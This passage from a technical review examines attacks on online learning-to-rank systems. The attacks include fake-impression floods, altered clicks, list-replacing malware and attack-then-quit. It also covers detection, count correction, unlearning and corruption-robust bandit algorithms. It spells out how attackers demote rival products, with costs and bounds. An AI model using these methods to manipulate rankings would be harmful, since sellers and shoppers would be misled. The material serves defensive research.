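Their more realistic simulation has ten products with click probabilities between 2% and 30%, and customers who look at the top four. Of two million visitors, about 20,000 are fake, nearly all of them among the first 27,000. The fake visitors withhold clicks from products such as the third and fourth best, and click the sixth and seventh best. In 100 runs, CascadeUCB typically settled on a ranking with the promoted products in the top four and kept losing clicks until the end. The simulation shows that the problem does not depend on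 a click probability of 1 or on having only two products, but it doesn't separate the effect of the withheld clicks from that of the false ones.

Most differences between a real shop and the two examples help the target. A lamp that drops from second place to sixth still gets some views. The shop can also use sales figures and product descriptions, and an established lamp has thousands of genuine impressions from before the attack. The real case closest to the examples is probably a new product in a category where shoppers rarely scroll, because its first hundred visitors could be mostly fake.

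### Three kinds of attacker

Golrezaei and colleagues assume an attacker who adds fake sessions to the log but does not change real customers' records. Others assume an attacker who alters real users' feedback before the ranking system receives it, or one who alters the list that real users see.

The last two need much more access, because an attacker would have to break into the shop's logging system or control software on customers' devices. Wang and colleagues relate altered feedback to click farms, but a click farm can only add clicks, not remove a real customer's. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers, although anyone can register fake accounts.

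Altering feedback is also far more efficient than adding false impressions. To halve the CTR of the lamp with 600 clicks in 10,000 impressions, an attacker can erase 300 clicks or add 10,000 unclicked impressions, so erasing one click has the same effect as adding about 33 false impressions. In general, if the final CTR is q, erasing one click is equivalent to adding 1/q unclicked impressions. At q = 2%, an attack that needs only 1,000 altered clicks would correspond to 50,000 false impressions.

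### Replacing what users see

Wang and colleagues' list-replacement attack, the browser malware described earlier, works against any ranker that shows the best list in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Suppose the shop shows five lamps at a time and the attacker wants to promote lamp A. He first adds nine unappealing products to the catalogue. Four are companions that will fill the list below lamp A, and five are decoys, which are even less appealing. Whenever the ranker includes any of the shop's other lamps in a list, the attacker's software replaces that lamp with a decoy on the customer's screen.

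The shop records the customer's non-clicks against the replaced lamps. Her behaviour is genuine, so the false records follow the same click model as the true ones. The ranker eventually scores lamp A and its four companions above all other products. It then stops showing the others, and the attacker has almost nothing left to replace.

The cost, counted in replaced items, is at most

K × R(T) / Δ

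where K is the length of the list, R(T) is the ranker's regret and Δ is the smallest expected loss of clicks in a round when the list includes an item the attacker has to replace. A ranker that learns quickly has low regret and is therefore cheaper to attack.

For CascadeUCB1, Wang and colleagues also give an explicit bound on the number of rounds in which the target is not on top. With 50 items, five places, a target of attractiveness 0.5 and replacements that nobody clicks, the bound is about 260,000 rounds in a run of a million. If the target's attractiveness is 0.1, the bound is about 6.5 million rounds, which is more than the whole run and so guarantees nothing.

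The attack worked better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Wang and colleagues tested it on 50 synthetic items, with attractiveness drawn at random between 0 and 1, and on films from the MovieLens rating data, for which they simulated clicks from the probability that a random user would give the film at least three stars. The attack succeeded against all five rankers tested, including CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB. Under the position-based model, TopRank identified the target as the best item after about 500 rounds, and BatchRank did so after about 60,000.

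### Attacking and then quitting

The list-replacement attacker has to be ready to act for as long as the ranker keeps testing other products. Wang and colleagues' other attack, attack-then-quit, alters clicks for a short period and then stops. During that period, the ranker receives a click every time the target appears and no clicks on any other product.

BatchRank starts with all the items in one group and gives each the same number of impressions. When some items appear clearly better than the rest, it splits the group and places those items higher from then on. The attack exploits this by trying to cause a wrong split, which later clicks cannot undo. TopRank similarly records when one item beats another and places the winner higher from then on.

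For BatchRank, the attack needs 16L log T rounds and alters at most K clicks per round, where L is the number of items, T the total number of rounds and K the number of places in the ranking. With 50 items, five places and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 rounds and at most about 55,000 altered clicks. For TopRank, the corresponding formula gives about 4,100 rounds. In experiments on synthetic and film data, the target item stayed in first place for nearly the whole run.

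A flood of impressions without clicks would not have this effect on BatchRank or TopRank. BatchRank estimates attractiveness separately for each stage of testing, so a stage without clicks wastes time but does not make it split the group. TopRank compares clicks on pairs of items, and a session without clicks adds nothing to either item's count. Both rankers can make permanent mistakes, but an attacker needs false clicks to cause them.

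### Turning clicks into non-clicks

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker similar powers for the whole run. In every round he sees the list and the real clicks, and can change them before the ranker receives them. Because the list must hold K items, he picks K − 1 others to appear with the target and leaves their clicks alone. For every other item, he erases enough clicks to keep its average below a cautious estimate of the target's by a margin Δ₀.

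A click is either 0 or 1, so the attacker can't lower an average by exactly the amount he wants. Sometimes even erasing the latest click would not bring an item's average below the current estimate of the target. He then uses the last estimate for which this was possible. Zuo and colleagues prove that he can always meet this weaker condition with a valid change.

Against ordinary UCB with one item per round, the target appears in all but at most

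(L − 1) × (1 + 3 log T / Δ₀²)

rounds, with high probability. The number of erased clicks grows in proportion to log T. One experiment has two items, Δ₀ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is about 7,200 rounds for the target. The bound for PBM-UCB has a similar form but gets worse if people seldom examine the last position.

The bound for the cascade model is much weaker in practice because it divides by the product of the attractiveness of the K − 1 best items. Zuo and colleagues' film experiment has 100 films, ten places and 100,000 rounds. Even if the nine best films each had an attractiveness of 0.9, the bound with the same margin would allow 3.2 million failures, so the experiment is the only evidence for a run of 100,000 rounds.

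In the experiments, the attack put the target in the list about as often as a cruder attack that erases every click outside the chosen set, but it altered fewer clicks (see the table).

| Click model | Synthetic data, 16 items and eight places | MovieLens, 100 films and ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 50% fewer | 40% fewer |
| Cascade | About 30% fewer | More than 50% fewer |

These figures measure savings over a crude method. They don't show the smallest attack that would succeed, which Zuo and colleagues note nobody has established. They also describe an attack that doesn't require knowing which algorithm the shop uses. It erases clicks at random with calculated probabilities and works against any ranker that makes at most about log T mistakes, but the attack has to be larger.

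The attack on PBM-UCB only turns clicks into non-clicks, so it distorts the estimates in the same direction as a flood of unclicked impressions. The attack on CascadeUCB sometimes also creates a false click further down the list. Neither theorem applies directly to an attacker who can only add sessions.

### When the attacker can only add records

In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) study an attacker who doesn't see other users' clicks. Like the one in Theorem 1, their attack on CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB has a silent phase, then a clicking phase, then no interference. They tested it with ten films, three places and 500,000 rounds. It took 11,265 false rounds against CascadeUCB1 and 12,811 against PBM-UCB, less than 3% of the total in both cases, and the promoted films then appeared more often than any others. A simple version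 of attack-then-quit with the same number of false rounds failed.

The formulas for CascadeUCB1 imply that about 10,260 of the 11,265 false rounds belonged to the silent phase, which contains no clicks. The length of this phase grows with the inverse square of a parameter that has to be smaller than the attractiveness of every promoted film. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had a value of about 0.08. At 0.02, the same formulas require about 167,000 false rounds, a third of the entire run. A shorter attack might still succeed, but the proof would not cover it.

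The attack that Zeng and colleagues describe is the closest to impression flooding because it needs no false clicks. The attacker adds records with the lowest possible reward to every item except the one he wants to promote. If a click counts as 1 and a non-click as 0, these records are unclicked impressions. He waits until an item has about log T/δ₀² records, where δ₀ is a parameter he chooses, then adds enough false records to bring its average safely below the promoted item's.

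Zeng and colleagues use a version of UCB with a log t term, so the bonus of a hidden item keeps growing. But they prove that, with high probability, an item with N records stays hidden until at least round exp(N × δ₀²). With δ₀ = 0.1, about 1,400 records keep it hidden for a million rounds, and every 69 additional records double that time. In a shop with 1,000 relevant searches a day, a million rounds take almost three years.

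Their main theorem needs some adjustment for clicks. It assumes that the promoted item's average reward is above the lowest possible reward by a certain gap. With their constants, that gap would have to exceed 3, but a click is worth only 1. They also give a weaker condition, which can hold once the promoted item has been shown often enough. Even so, the attack needs many records when click rates are low. If the promoted item has a CTR of 2%, each item the attacker wants to hide needs roughly 78,000 records, genuine and false together, to stay hidden for a million rounds.

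Zeng and colleagues also assume the attacker can add a record for any item, whether or not the system showed it. A fake visitor to a shop, however, sees only the list the ranker returns, which may include the attacker's own product and many others he doesn't want to harm. He can target the fake impressions better with the methods from the ad auctions, such as withdrawing his own listing. Otherwise, many of them fall on products he doesn't care about, just as half of the impressions in the silent phase of Theorem 1 fall on the product he wants to promote.

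## Finding false impressions and removing them

Most shoppers don't click most of what a shop shows them, so a missing click is hardly evidence of a fake visitor. A product with a CTR of 2% has about a 13% chance of getting no clicks in 100 impressions, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance of getting none in 1,000. In a shop with a million such products, about 130,000 would have no clicks after their first 100 impressions, but almost certainly all of them would have at least one click after 1,000.

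These figures assume that shoppers like every product equally. A lamp with a true CTR of 0.2% has a 14% chance of getting no clicks in 1,000 impressions, so a long run without clicks may only mean that the lamp is unpopular. The shop learns more by comparing the lamp's recent CTR with its past CTR, or its CTR among one group of visitors with its CTR among the rest.

A flood from one source is easy to find this way, because no ordinary shopper loads the desk-lamp page 10,000 times without clicking. But if 10,000 accounts load it once each, each one looks normal. At Taobao, at least three quarters of the lists drew no click either. The shop then has to find something the fake accounts share, such as a browser version, a network or a sign-up date.

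Suppose the false searches all come from an old browser that few customers use. In the running example, 6% of genuine searches lead to a click on the target lamp. If 500 searches from this browser lead to none, the probability of that happening by chance is about 4 in 100 trillion. But if 50,000 genuine searches also come from this browser, the shop sees about 3,000 clicks where it expected 3,030, and that difference of 30 is smaller than the standard deviation of about 53.

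Daswani and colleagues describe the same difficulty with click fraud. Investigators need chunks of data that are large enough to test but small enough that the fraud doesn't disappear among genuine clicks. Testing many chunks to find the right one also creates false alarms. A group of 100 honest searches has a 0.2% chance of including no click on the target, so a shop that checks 10,000 such groups should expect about 20 false alarms.

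### Identifying automated traffic

The easiest impressions to reject come from programs that identify themselves. To detect programs that pretend to be ordinary browsers, Daswani and colleagues suggest ad code that makes the browser run a calculation and return the result. A simple scraper can't run the code, and the results from a more capable one may not follow the distribution that the ad network expects from real browsers.

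Malware on a real person's computer is much harder to recognise. *ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013) describes TDL4, a network of infected computers used for click fraud. It uses real browsers, waits for the computer's owner to do something first, and clicks only once per IP address per day. The paper argues that malware with complete control of a computer can easily fake all the usual signs of a human visitor.

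Some filters work immediately, and others look back over days of traffic. Daswani and colleagues prefer immediate filters where possible, but an attack of a few clicks a day may only become visible after many days. An ad network can refund advertisers for false clicks it discovers late, but an advertiser may already have missed that day's auctions. A shop can also restore the CTR of a product flooded with false impressions, but it can't bring back the customers who missed the product in the meantime.

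Google's current advice to advertisers is mostly about clicks. It says that Google automatically filters out invalid clicks and that they don't affect an account's statistics. It doesn't promise the same for impressions, although Google says elsewhere that it analyses both. Advertisers can block their ads from appearing to particular internet addresses, which would stop false impressions that come from a few machines. They can also ask Google to investigate invalid clicks or sudden cost increases. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) carried a headline about new Google AI that reduced invalid ad traffic by 40% in some cases. That figure is Google's own, and it doesn't show how much invalid traffic remains.

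Most of the public evidence on these defences concerns Google. It does not show how Amazon or Taobao filter the impressions they use to rank products.

### Comparing traffic with its expected level

Google already had an automated check for unusual numbers of impressions without clicks in 2005. According to ClickZ, a team of analysts also investigated cases that advertisers reported. Such a check should easily detect a burst like the one Leino described. With 108,000 impressions in a day and a normal CTR of 2%, Google would expect 2,160 clicks and see about 160. The shortfall is more than 40 times the normal random variation.

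The alarm would also go off when a magazine cover sends thousands of people to search for a celebrity. One way to tell such a surge from an attack is to check for clicks on the other results. People who search because of the news probably click something, while a simple flood of false impressions adds no clicks anywhere on the page. An attacker can hide this difference by having the fake visitors click other results.

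A slow flood is harder to detect. If someone adds 10% to the ad's usual 8,000 daily impressions, Google would expect 176 clicks a day and see 160, which is an ordinary fluctuation. After 30 days, the total would be 480 clicks short, or nearly seven standard deviations. But a price change or a new season could also reduce CTR that much. The attacker may therefore escape notice, but he lowers the CTR by only 9%.

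New products have no established CTR to compare against. If a lamp has 2 clicks in 100 impressions, its true CTR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The shop can compare it with the average for new lamps, but a lamp flooded with false impressions may then look like one of the many unpopular new lamps. The number of impressions is a better clue, especially if one new lamp receives far more than others in similar positions.

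### Limiting how much one visitor counts

A shop can also reduce the damage from visitors it fails to identify. Google's *Modifying search result ranking based on implicit user feedback*, a patent first applied for in 2006, proposes limiting each visitor to one vote for each combination of query and web page. The method distinguishes visitors by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or by cookie (a small file that identifies a browser).

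The patent applies this rule to clicks, but a shop could apply it to impressions. If the 10,000 fake searches come from 100 accounts, the shop would count only 100 of them, and the target's CTR would fall from 6% to 5.9% instead of 3%. If they come from 10,000 accounts, the rule removes none of them.

The limit still makes the attack more expensive. Dave and colleagues cite a 2011 price of 18 cents per computer for installing unwanted software, so 10,000 computers would cost $1,800. That is a lot to spend on attacking one desk lamp, but the attacker can use the same computers against other products.

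The patent also proposes ignoring visitors whose click positions, viewing times or click rates look unnatural. Fake visitors who never click have no click positions or viewing times to examine. Another safeguard is to ignore all click signals for a query that appears to be under attack, for example because its visitors have an odd mix of browsers and cookie ages. This would also discard the genuine clicks that had put a good result on top, so an attacker could exploit the safeguard by making the attack obvious.

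### What is known about Google Search

A patent doesn't prove that Google uses the method. The US antitrust case against Google provides better, though incomplete, evidence of what it uses. An exhibit quoted by Search Engine Roundtable describes an early signal that compared how often a link was shown with how often people clicked it. The signal favoured links that were already at the top, so an engineer developed a way to correct for position.

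Later accounts put more weight on what happens after the click. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), the click signal is how long users historically stayed on a page before returning to the results. The 2006 patent contains a measure of this kind:

score = weighted clicks / (all clicks + S₀)

Longer visits get more weight, and the constant S₀ keeps the score low when there are few clicks. If a page has 100 clicks with a total weight of 80, and S₀ is 25, the score is 0.64. Unclicked impressions don't appear in the formula, so a flood of them has no direct effect on the score. But if the page loses rank for another reason and gets only 10 clicks with a total weight of 8, its score falls to 0.23, even though visitors like it just as much.

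Other evidence suggests that Google has not abandoned impressions. Leaked Google documentation lists impressions alongside clicks for each query and web address. Another patent, Google's *Evaluating website properties by partitioning user feedback*, describes using click and impression counts to evaluate a whole website for ranking.

The leaked Google documentation also mentions "squashed" and "unsquashed" versions of both counts. Squashing probably means compressing large numbers so that each additional event adds less, but the documentation gives no formula. Suppose it took the logarithm of one plus each count. For an item with 160 clicks in 8,000 impressions, 100,000 false impressions would lower the ratio of the squashed counts by 22% and the ordinary CTR by 93%. But an item that really did get 160 clicks in 108,000 impressions would also look much better than it should.

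Another field in the leaked documentation adjusts for a visitor's IP address using a "bad fraction". It isn't clear whether "bad" refers to fraud or to clicks that left people unsatisfied. According to the notes of the call with Kim, the leak does not include Google's curves and thresholds. Without them, nobody outside Google can calculate whether false impressions would lower a search result, or how many it would take.

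### Looking for abnormal profit

Dave and colleagues designed ViceROI to look for website owners who earn too much from clicks on the ads they display. Click fraud can lead to prosecution, so a dishonest owner should want a higher return than an honest one. This approach requires few assumptions about how the fake traffic works.

Dave and colleagues use revenue per visitor to estimate this return:

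1. For each website owner, ViceROI adds up the ad revenue from each visitor's clicks and takes the logarithm.
2. It sorts the visitors by revenue and records 100 evenly spaced points on the resulting curve.
3. It averages the curves of owners known to be honest.
4. It flags an owner whose curve is too far from this average, and the ad network stops charging for clicks from visitors in the abnormal part of the curve.

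In three weeks of logs from a large ad network, ViceROI caught 23.6% of the click spam with the limit on false positives set at 0.5%, and 88.3% of what it flagged was spam. It flagged more clicks than 98% of the network's existing filters did and had a lower false-positive rate than 73% of them. It also found six very different kinds of fraud without special rules for each.

The method remains useful even if fraudsters know how it works. In simulations, a dishonest owner escaped detection once about half of his traffic was genuine. He could also escape by spreading the same clicks over a hundred times as many infected computers, but this would cut his profit by up to 99%.

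Looking for abnormal revenue per visitor mostly fails to detect impression flooding, because the attacker receives no payment for a false impression. He profits later, when his own product sells better, but every other seller who moved past the target in the ranking benefits too. Flagging sellers whose sales rose after a flood would therefore mostly catch innocent ones.

The exception is the website owner who adds unclicked impressions to hide his own click fraud. He still earns money per click, so ViceROI could catch him, and the network could then discard all the impressions from his site.

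A shop could still look for behaviour that the attack requires. Suppose a seller has paused his listing 5% of the time, and five floods hit his rivals, all during those pauses. If the pauses had nothing to do with the floods, the chance of this would be about 3 in 10 million. But the shop needs several floods to collect this evidence, and a seller with a long sales history can harm a newcomer without pausing his own listing.

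### What filtering costs

A filter that works well on click fraud may work badly on data where fraud is rare. The ViceROI figures imply that about 14% of the test data was spam. With the same error rates, a filter applied to a million genuine impressions and 10,000 false ones would discard 5,000 of the genuine impressions and only 2,360 of the false ones.

Losing 0.5% of genuine impressions can matter because filters are more likely to make mistakes about particular groups. If the mistakes were random, a loss that small would hardly matter. Daswani and colleagues note that many customers of America Online or a mobile carrier could share one IP address. A limit of one vote per address would count them all as one customer, and products popular with them would lose rank.

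A shop could leave a suspicious visit out of its ranking data and still show the visitor its normal results. Similarly, when Google rejects an ad click, it still sends the person to the advertiser's page but doesn't charge the advertiser. This avoids turning away real customers and gives fraudsters no immediate sign that Google caught them.

Detection also reduces users' privacy. To connect thousands of small visits, the shop has to keep IP addresses, cookies and browsing histories long enough to compare them. If it deletes these records after a month, it can't use them to investigate a slow flood later. Google's leaked documentation describes a count of distinct users for privacy-related filtering. If Google drops entries with too few users, it would incidentally remove single-source floods on rare queries, along with genuine evidence about niche pages.

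Daswani and colleagues argue that ad networks must keep their detection rules secret. Otherwise, an advertiser could click his own ad a few times, check which clicks he paid for, and gradually work out the rules. Dave and colleagues consider this secrecy a weak defence. They cite a 2012 study in which major ad networks missed attacks that accounted for an estimated 10–25% of the clicks. Secrecy also makes it hard for an honest seller to challenge a decision, as the advertising agency in the MediaPost case found.

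Complaints are a limited safeguard. Google reported in 2007 that it automatically rejected less than 10% of ad clicks, and that advertisers' inquiries led it to reject less than another 0.02%. Most inquiries turned out to concern poorly managed campaigns or websites. Sellers are even less likely to report false impressions in unpaid product search, because they receive no bill that could make them suspicious.

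AI agents that shop for real buyers make distinguishing people from software less useful for finding false impressions. Discarding an agent's visit loses evidence of what a customer wanted, but counting every product it didn't click as a rejection may be equally wrong, because the agent may have compared them all from the list of results.

Separate counts for agents would be a sensible compromise. Google's leaked documentation describes a field for grouping click and impression data by device, country and other attributes, so this is at least technically feasible. The shop could use the agents' counts to rank products for other agents, so that a scraper pretending to be a shopping agent would affect only that ranking. An attacker pretending to be a person would still affect the main ranking.

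### Correcting the counts

The shop can subtract the false impressions it finds from the CTR's denominator, but removing only some of them helps less than one might expect. The table shows the target's CTR after the plain flood, when half of its 20,000 impressions are false.

| Share of false impressions removed | Target's CTR |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 23.6%, as for click spam in the ViceROI test | 3.4% |
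| 50% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 5.5% |
| All | 6.0% |

Removing half of the false impressions recovers only a third of the loss.

The shop should also remove whole sessions. In the clicking variant, 500 of the 10,000 fake visitors click the rival. If the shop removes only the 9,500 sessions without clicks, the rival has a CTR of 7.0% and the target 5.7%. This would help the attacker, because it leaves his false clicks in the data and deletes the impressions that diluted them. Removing all 10,000 sessions restores the rival's CTR to 2.4% and the target's to 6%.

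Removing false impressions once may not be enough. ClickZ reports that they kept coming back in Leino's account after Google erased them.

If nobody corrects the counts, old records may eventually expire. Google's Navboost adjusts search rankings using clicks from the last 13 months, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Search Engine Land reports that the period was 18 months before 2017. Google's *Modifying search result ranking based on a temporal element of user feedback* describes weighting clicks by age instead, once a query has enough of them, for example 100.

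Navboost should be fairly easy to correct. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, said it was a big table and not a machine-learning system, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025). A US Department of Justice exhibit similarly describes a lookup table with counts of user activity for each query and document. If Google finds false records in such a table, it can delete them and recalculate the affected entries.

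### Repairing a trained model

Google's RankEmbed models learn from click and query data and from human ratings, according to a court document quoted by Search Engine Journal. They would need a different repair, because deleting a false record from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

In the simple click-prediction model, the target's predicted CTR stays at 3% after the shop deletes the false sessions. New clicks from real customers will correct it, but with a step size of 0.01, the prediction needs about 4,200 genuine impressions to get back to 5.5%. That takes twelve weeks if only 50 shoppers a day see the lamp.

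Retraining from scratch on the cleaned log removes the influence of every false record the shop has found. It also corrects other lamps' scores and any examination probabilities the model estimated from the false sessions. If the shop saved a copy of the model from before the flood, it can start there and repeat only the later training. Neither method recovers the genuine clicks the target lost while it ranked too low, so the new model has less evidence about the target than it would have had without the attack.

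Ranking systems that learn while serving users also need to undo earlier decisions. In the two-product example from Golrezaei and colleagues, deleting the false records leaves the better product with no impressions, so UCB would try it again. But BatchRank would have to rebuild its groups, because a split caused by false clicks would otherwise keep the target in the lower group even after those clicks are deleted.

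Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected data from a model without retraining it. Most practical methods only approximate retraining. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of these methods can depend on chance. The researchers trained image classifiers from 75 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, and then tried to make each classifier forget a category of images.

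With a corrected version of the SSD method, accuracy on the forgotten images had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across the trained models. Accuracy barely varied with another method, Random Labels. Lanyon and colleagues also found that results depended on the training seed in federated learning to rank, so the problem is not limited to images.

Repairing a flooded product also differs from forgetting a category of images, because the repair has to remove the effect of the false non-clicks while keeping that of the genuine ones, often for the same lamp and query. A successful repair would bring the scores of the target and similar lamps close to those a retrained model gives them. The shop can't check this directly without the retraining it wanted to avoid. It could test the method on smaller models with artificial floods, using several training seeds, before relying on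 it for the full ranking model.

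## Learning algorithms that tolerate false feedback

Retraining and unlearning help only with false sessions that the shop has found. Some researchers have instead designed ranking algorithms that should reach a good order without identifying the fake visitors. To allow for false data, these algorithms require more evidence before ranking one product below another.

Learning algorithms that tolerate false feedback can't prevent all harm. If the first 1,000 visitors are fake and imitate shoppers with tastes opposite to those of genuine shoppers, the shop needs roughly as many genuine visitors to outweigh them, and those visitors see a poor ranking in the meantime. The realistic aim is a loss that grows with the amount of feedback the attacker can falsify (the corruption budget) but only slowly with the total number of visits. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang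 and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that some loss in proportion to the budget is unavoidable even when the system shows only one item at a time.

### Fake-Aware Ranking

Golrezaei and colleagues propose an algorithm called Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR) for a platform that knows the number of fake visitors, F. They suggest that a platform could estimate F from past data even if it can't identify individual fakes.

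For each product, FAR computes a click rate r, which is the number of clicks divided by η, the number of visitors who appear to have examined the product. It then gives this rate a margin of error:

w = √(log(2nT/δ) / η) + F/η

Here n is the number of products, T is the number of visits and δ is 1/(nT). The square root allows for chance. The term F/η allows for fake visitors, who can falsify at most F of the η records and so can't move the click rate by more than F/η. FAR concludes that product j is better than product i only when

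r_j − w_j ≥ r_i + w_i

In other words, the most pessimistic estimate for j must be at least as high as the most optimistic one for i.

FAR stores these conclusions in a graph, with an arrow from each worse product to the better one. To build a list, it repeatedly picks a product that has no arrow to any product not yet placed. If several qualify, it picks the one that the fewest visitors have examined. For example, if the only arrow runs from lamp C to lamp A, and fewer visitors have examined lamp B than lamp A, the list is B, A, C.

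This caution works well in the two-product example where about 760 fake visitors made UCB lose half a million clicks. Just after the attack, the margins of error are larger than 1, which is too large to tell the two products apart, so FAR keeps alternating them. FAR's formulas imply that it needs about 10,000 real customers to identify the better product and loses about 2,500 clicks in the meantime.

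FAR still counts false impressions as examinations. If an attacker floods only one lamp with them, FAR treats that lamp as well explored and places it below other undecided lamps until they have as many examinations. The delay is temporary but grows with the number of false impressions.

Theorem 2 bounds FAR's regret by

O(n²F + sum over all pairs of log(nT)/Δ)

where Δ is the difference in click probability between the two products in a pair, and the O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. With those factors included, the bound for ten products and 20,000 fake visitors is about 7.2 million lost clicks. That guarantees nothing in a run of two million visits, so the evidence for a run of this size has to come from simulation.

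Low click rates also slow FAR down. With ten products and a million visits, it needs about 1.3 million examinations of each lamp to tell a click probability of 2% from one of 1%, even if F is zero. Until then, it treats the lamps as tied and gives them about equal exposure. With probabilities of 30% and 20%, it needs about 13,000 examinations of each lamp if F is zero and 37,000 if F is 760.

### When the number of fake visitors is unknown

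Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC) doesn't need F. It runs about log₂(T) levels in parallel, or about 20 for a million visits, each with its own graph. For each visitor, FORC picks a level at random (level 1 about half the time, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth, and so on) and ranks the products by that level's graph.

The higher levels therefore receive few fake visitors. If 1,000 visitors are fake, level 10 receives about one of them on average. The proof shows that, with ten products and a million visits, level 10 almost certainly receives no more than 27 fakes. Its margin of error can therefore include a small fixed allowance for fakes, whatever F is.

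But level 10 also receives only about 1,000 of the million visitors, so it learns slowly on its own. FORC has the levels share information in both directions:

1. **Upward:** Each level adds the records of all lower levels to its own, at a reduced weight. At level 10 the weight is 1/1,024. This roughly doubles the level's evidence but adds only about one more fake visitor's worth of false records.
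2. **Downward:** When a level concludes that one product is better than another, FORC copies the conclusion to every lower level.

A conclusion copied to a lower level may contradict what that level has learned from fake visitors. The level's graph then contains a cycle, such as product 1 above product 6 and product 6 above product 1. FORC discards that graph and the graphs of all levels below it. If it later draws a discarded level, it uses the graph of the nearest higher level that still has one.

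FORC's regret bound is

O((n²F + log T) × sum over all pairs of log(nT)/Δ)

This bound multiplies F by the sum over pairs, whereas FAR's bound adds the two. The theoretical guarantee is weaker because the algorithm isn't given the number of fake visitors.

FORC nevertheless did better than FAR in Golrezaei and colleagues' ten-product simulation. CascadeUCB had lower regret than both at first but settled on a wrong ranking, while FAR and FORC took longer and reached the right one.

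One run shows how FORC recovered. After 50,000 visits, level 1 ranked the two promoted products on top, while level 4 had too little evidence to rank anything. By 150,000 visits, level 4 had enough evidence to rank product 1 above product 6. When FORC copied this ranking to level 1, it created a cycle, so FORC dropped level 1.

FAR was slower because of its allowance for F, which the researchers set to half of F, or about 10,000. If two products' click probabilities differ by 0.14, FAR needs more than 140,000 examinations of each before it can separate them. The corresponding allowance at each level of FORC was about 4. Both allowances were smaller than the ones in the proofs, so the theorems don't cover the simulated versions. The researchers also found that narrower margins made FAR more likely to settle on a wrong ranking.

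### Ruling products out

Xie and colleagues give impression flooding as one reason for their work, using the example of a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger an ad and doesn't click it, in order to help a rival. The attacker in their formal model is stronger because he can alter real users' feedback. A fake visitor who clicks nothing affects the record in the same way as a real visitor whose click the attacker erased, so a guarantee against a given number of altered visits also covers about that many fake ones.

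Their method excludes a product from first place on the list once one other product is clearly better, from second place once two are, and so on. A product excluded from every place no longer appears.

If the corruption level C is known, CascadeRKC runs a fast copy of this method with ordinary margins of error and a slow copy with wider ones. The slow copy handles only one visit in every C, so it is exposed to very little corruption. The fast copy also rules out whatever the slow copy rules out. If C is unknown, CascadeRAC replaces the two copies with about log T levels, which it samples at decreasing rates, as FORC does. It copies exclusions downward but doesn't share records upward.

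The regret bound for CascadeRAC is C multiplied by the number of products, the length of the list and two logarithms, and divided by the gap in click probability. The bound far exceeds the number of visits in the experiments, so again only the measured results are informative.

In the main experiment, the algorithms chose five of 500 items for each of a million simulated users. During an attack, the attacker erased every click on any item except the least attractive one. A periodic attack covered the first 10,000 of every 100,000 visits, and an early attack covered the first 100,000.

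| Algorithm | Regret, periodic attack | Regret, early attack |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC, which knows C | 2,499 | 68,876 |
| CascadeRAC | 4,930 | 72,468 |
| CascadeUCB1 | 23,290 | 134,457 |
| Ranked Bandits Algorithm | 31,318 | 81,415 |

CascadeRAC does very well against the periodic attack because it has already ruled out most bad items by the time later attacks begin, and erased clicks can't bring them back. It loses about 15 times as many clicks under the early attack. Its lead over CascadeUCB1 grows in this case, but its lead over the Ranked Bandits Algorithm, an older method for adversarial feedback, shrinks from about 26,000 clicks to 9,000. Xie and colleagues conclude that their advantage grows under the early attack, which is true only of the comparison with CascadeUCB1.

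This loss may be partly due to how long exclusions last. If an early attack makes a fast level exclude a good item from a place in the ranking, the item returns there only when the level has run out of other candidates. A new lamp whose first hundred visitors are mostly fake could therefore stay excluded after real visitors arrive.

### M²UCB-V and the calibrated median

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, try to filter the false records out of each item's estimate. Their algorithm, M²UCB-V, works as follows:

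1. It begins by showing every item 10C times, where C is the assumed amount of corruption.
2. It divides each item's records at random into blocks and takes the median of each block. With records of 0 and 1, the median is 1 if most of the block's impressions led to clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. It averages the medians and converts the average back into a click probability. For blocks of nine, a click probability of 30% gives a majority of clicks in about 9.9% of blocks, so an average of 9.9% becomes an estimate of 30%. The researchers call this step calibration.
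4. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, but makes the bonus smaller for items that people almost always or almost never click.
5. Because C is unknown, it runs copies that assume C is 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that perform clearly worse.

The claimed regret bound is

O(KC + K log T / Δ)

where K is the number of items to choose from, T is the number of visits and Δ is the smallest difference in click probability between an item that belongs on the best list and one that doesn't. C is the total corruption. It adds up the largest change the attacker makes to any shown item in each visit, so flipping clicks throughout a list counts once. The corruption now adds to the ordinary cost of learning instead of multiplying it, which would be a clear improvement over FORC and CascadeRAC.

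The tests used 529 businesses from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music service LastFM. Each run had 40,000 visits and lists of ten. The attacker reversed all the observed feedback in the first 0% to 25% of visits. The researchers compared M²UCB-V with four algorithms:

- CascadeUCB-V, which has optimal regret on honest data but no protection
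- FTRL, designed for both honest and fully adversarial feedback
- CascadeRAC
- CascadeCBARBAR, the researchers' own adaptation of a robust method for simpler rewards

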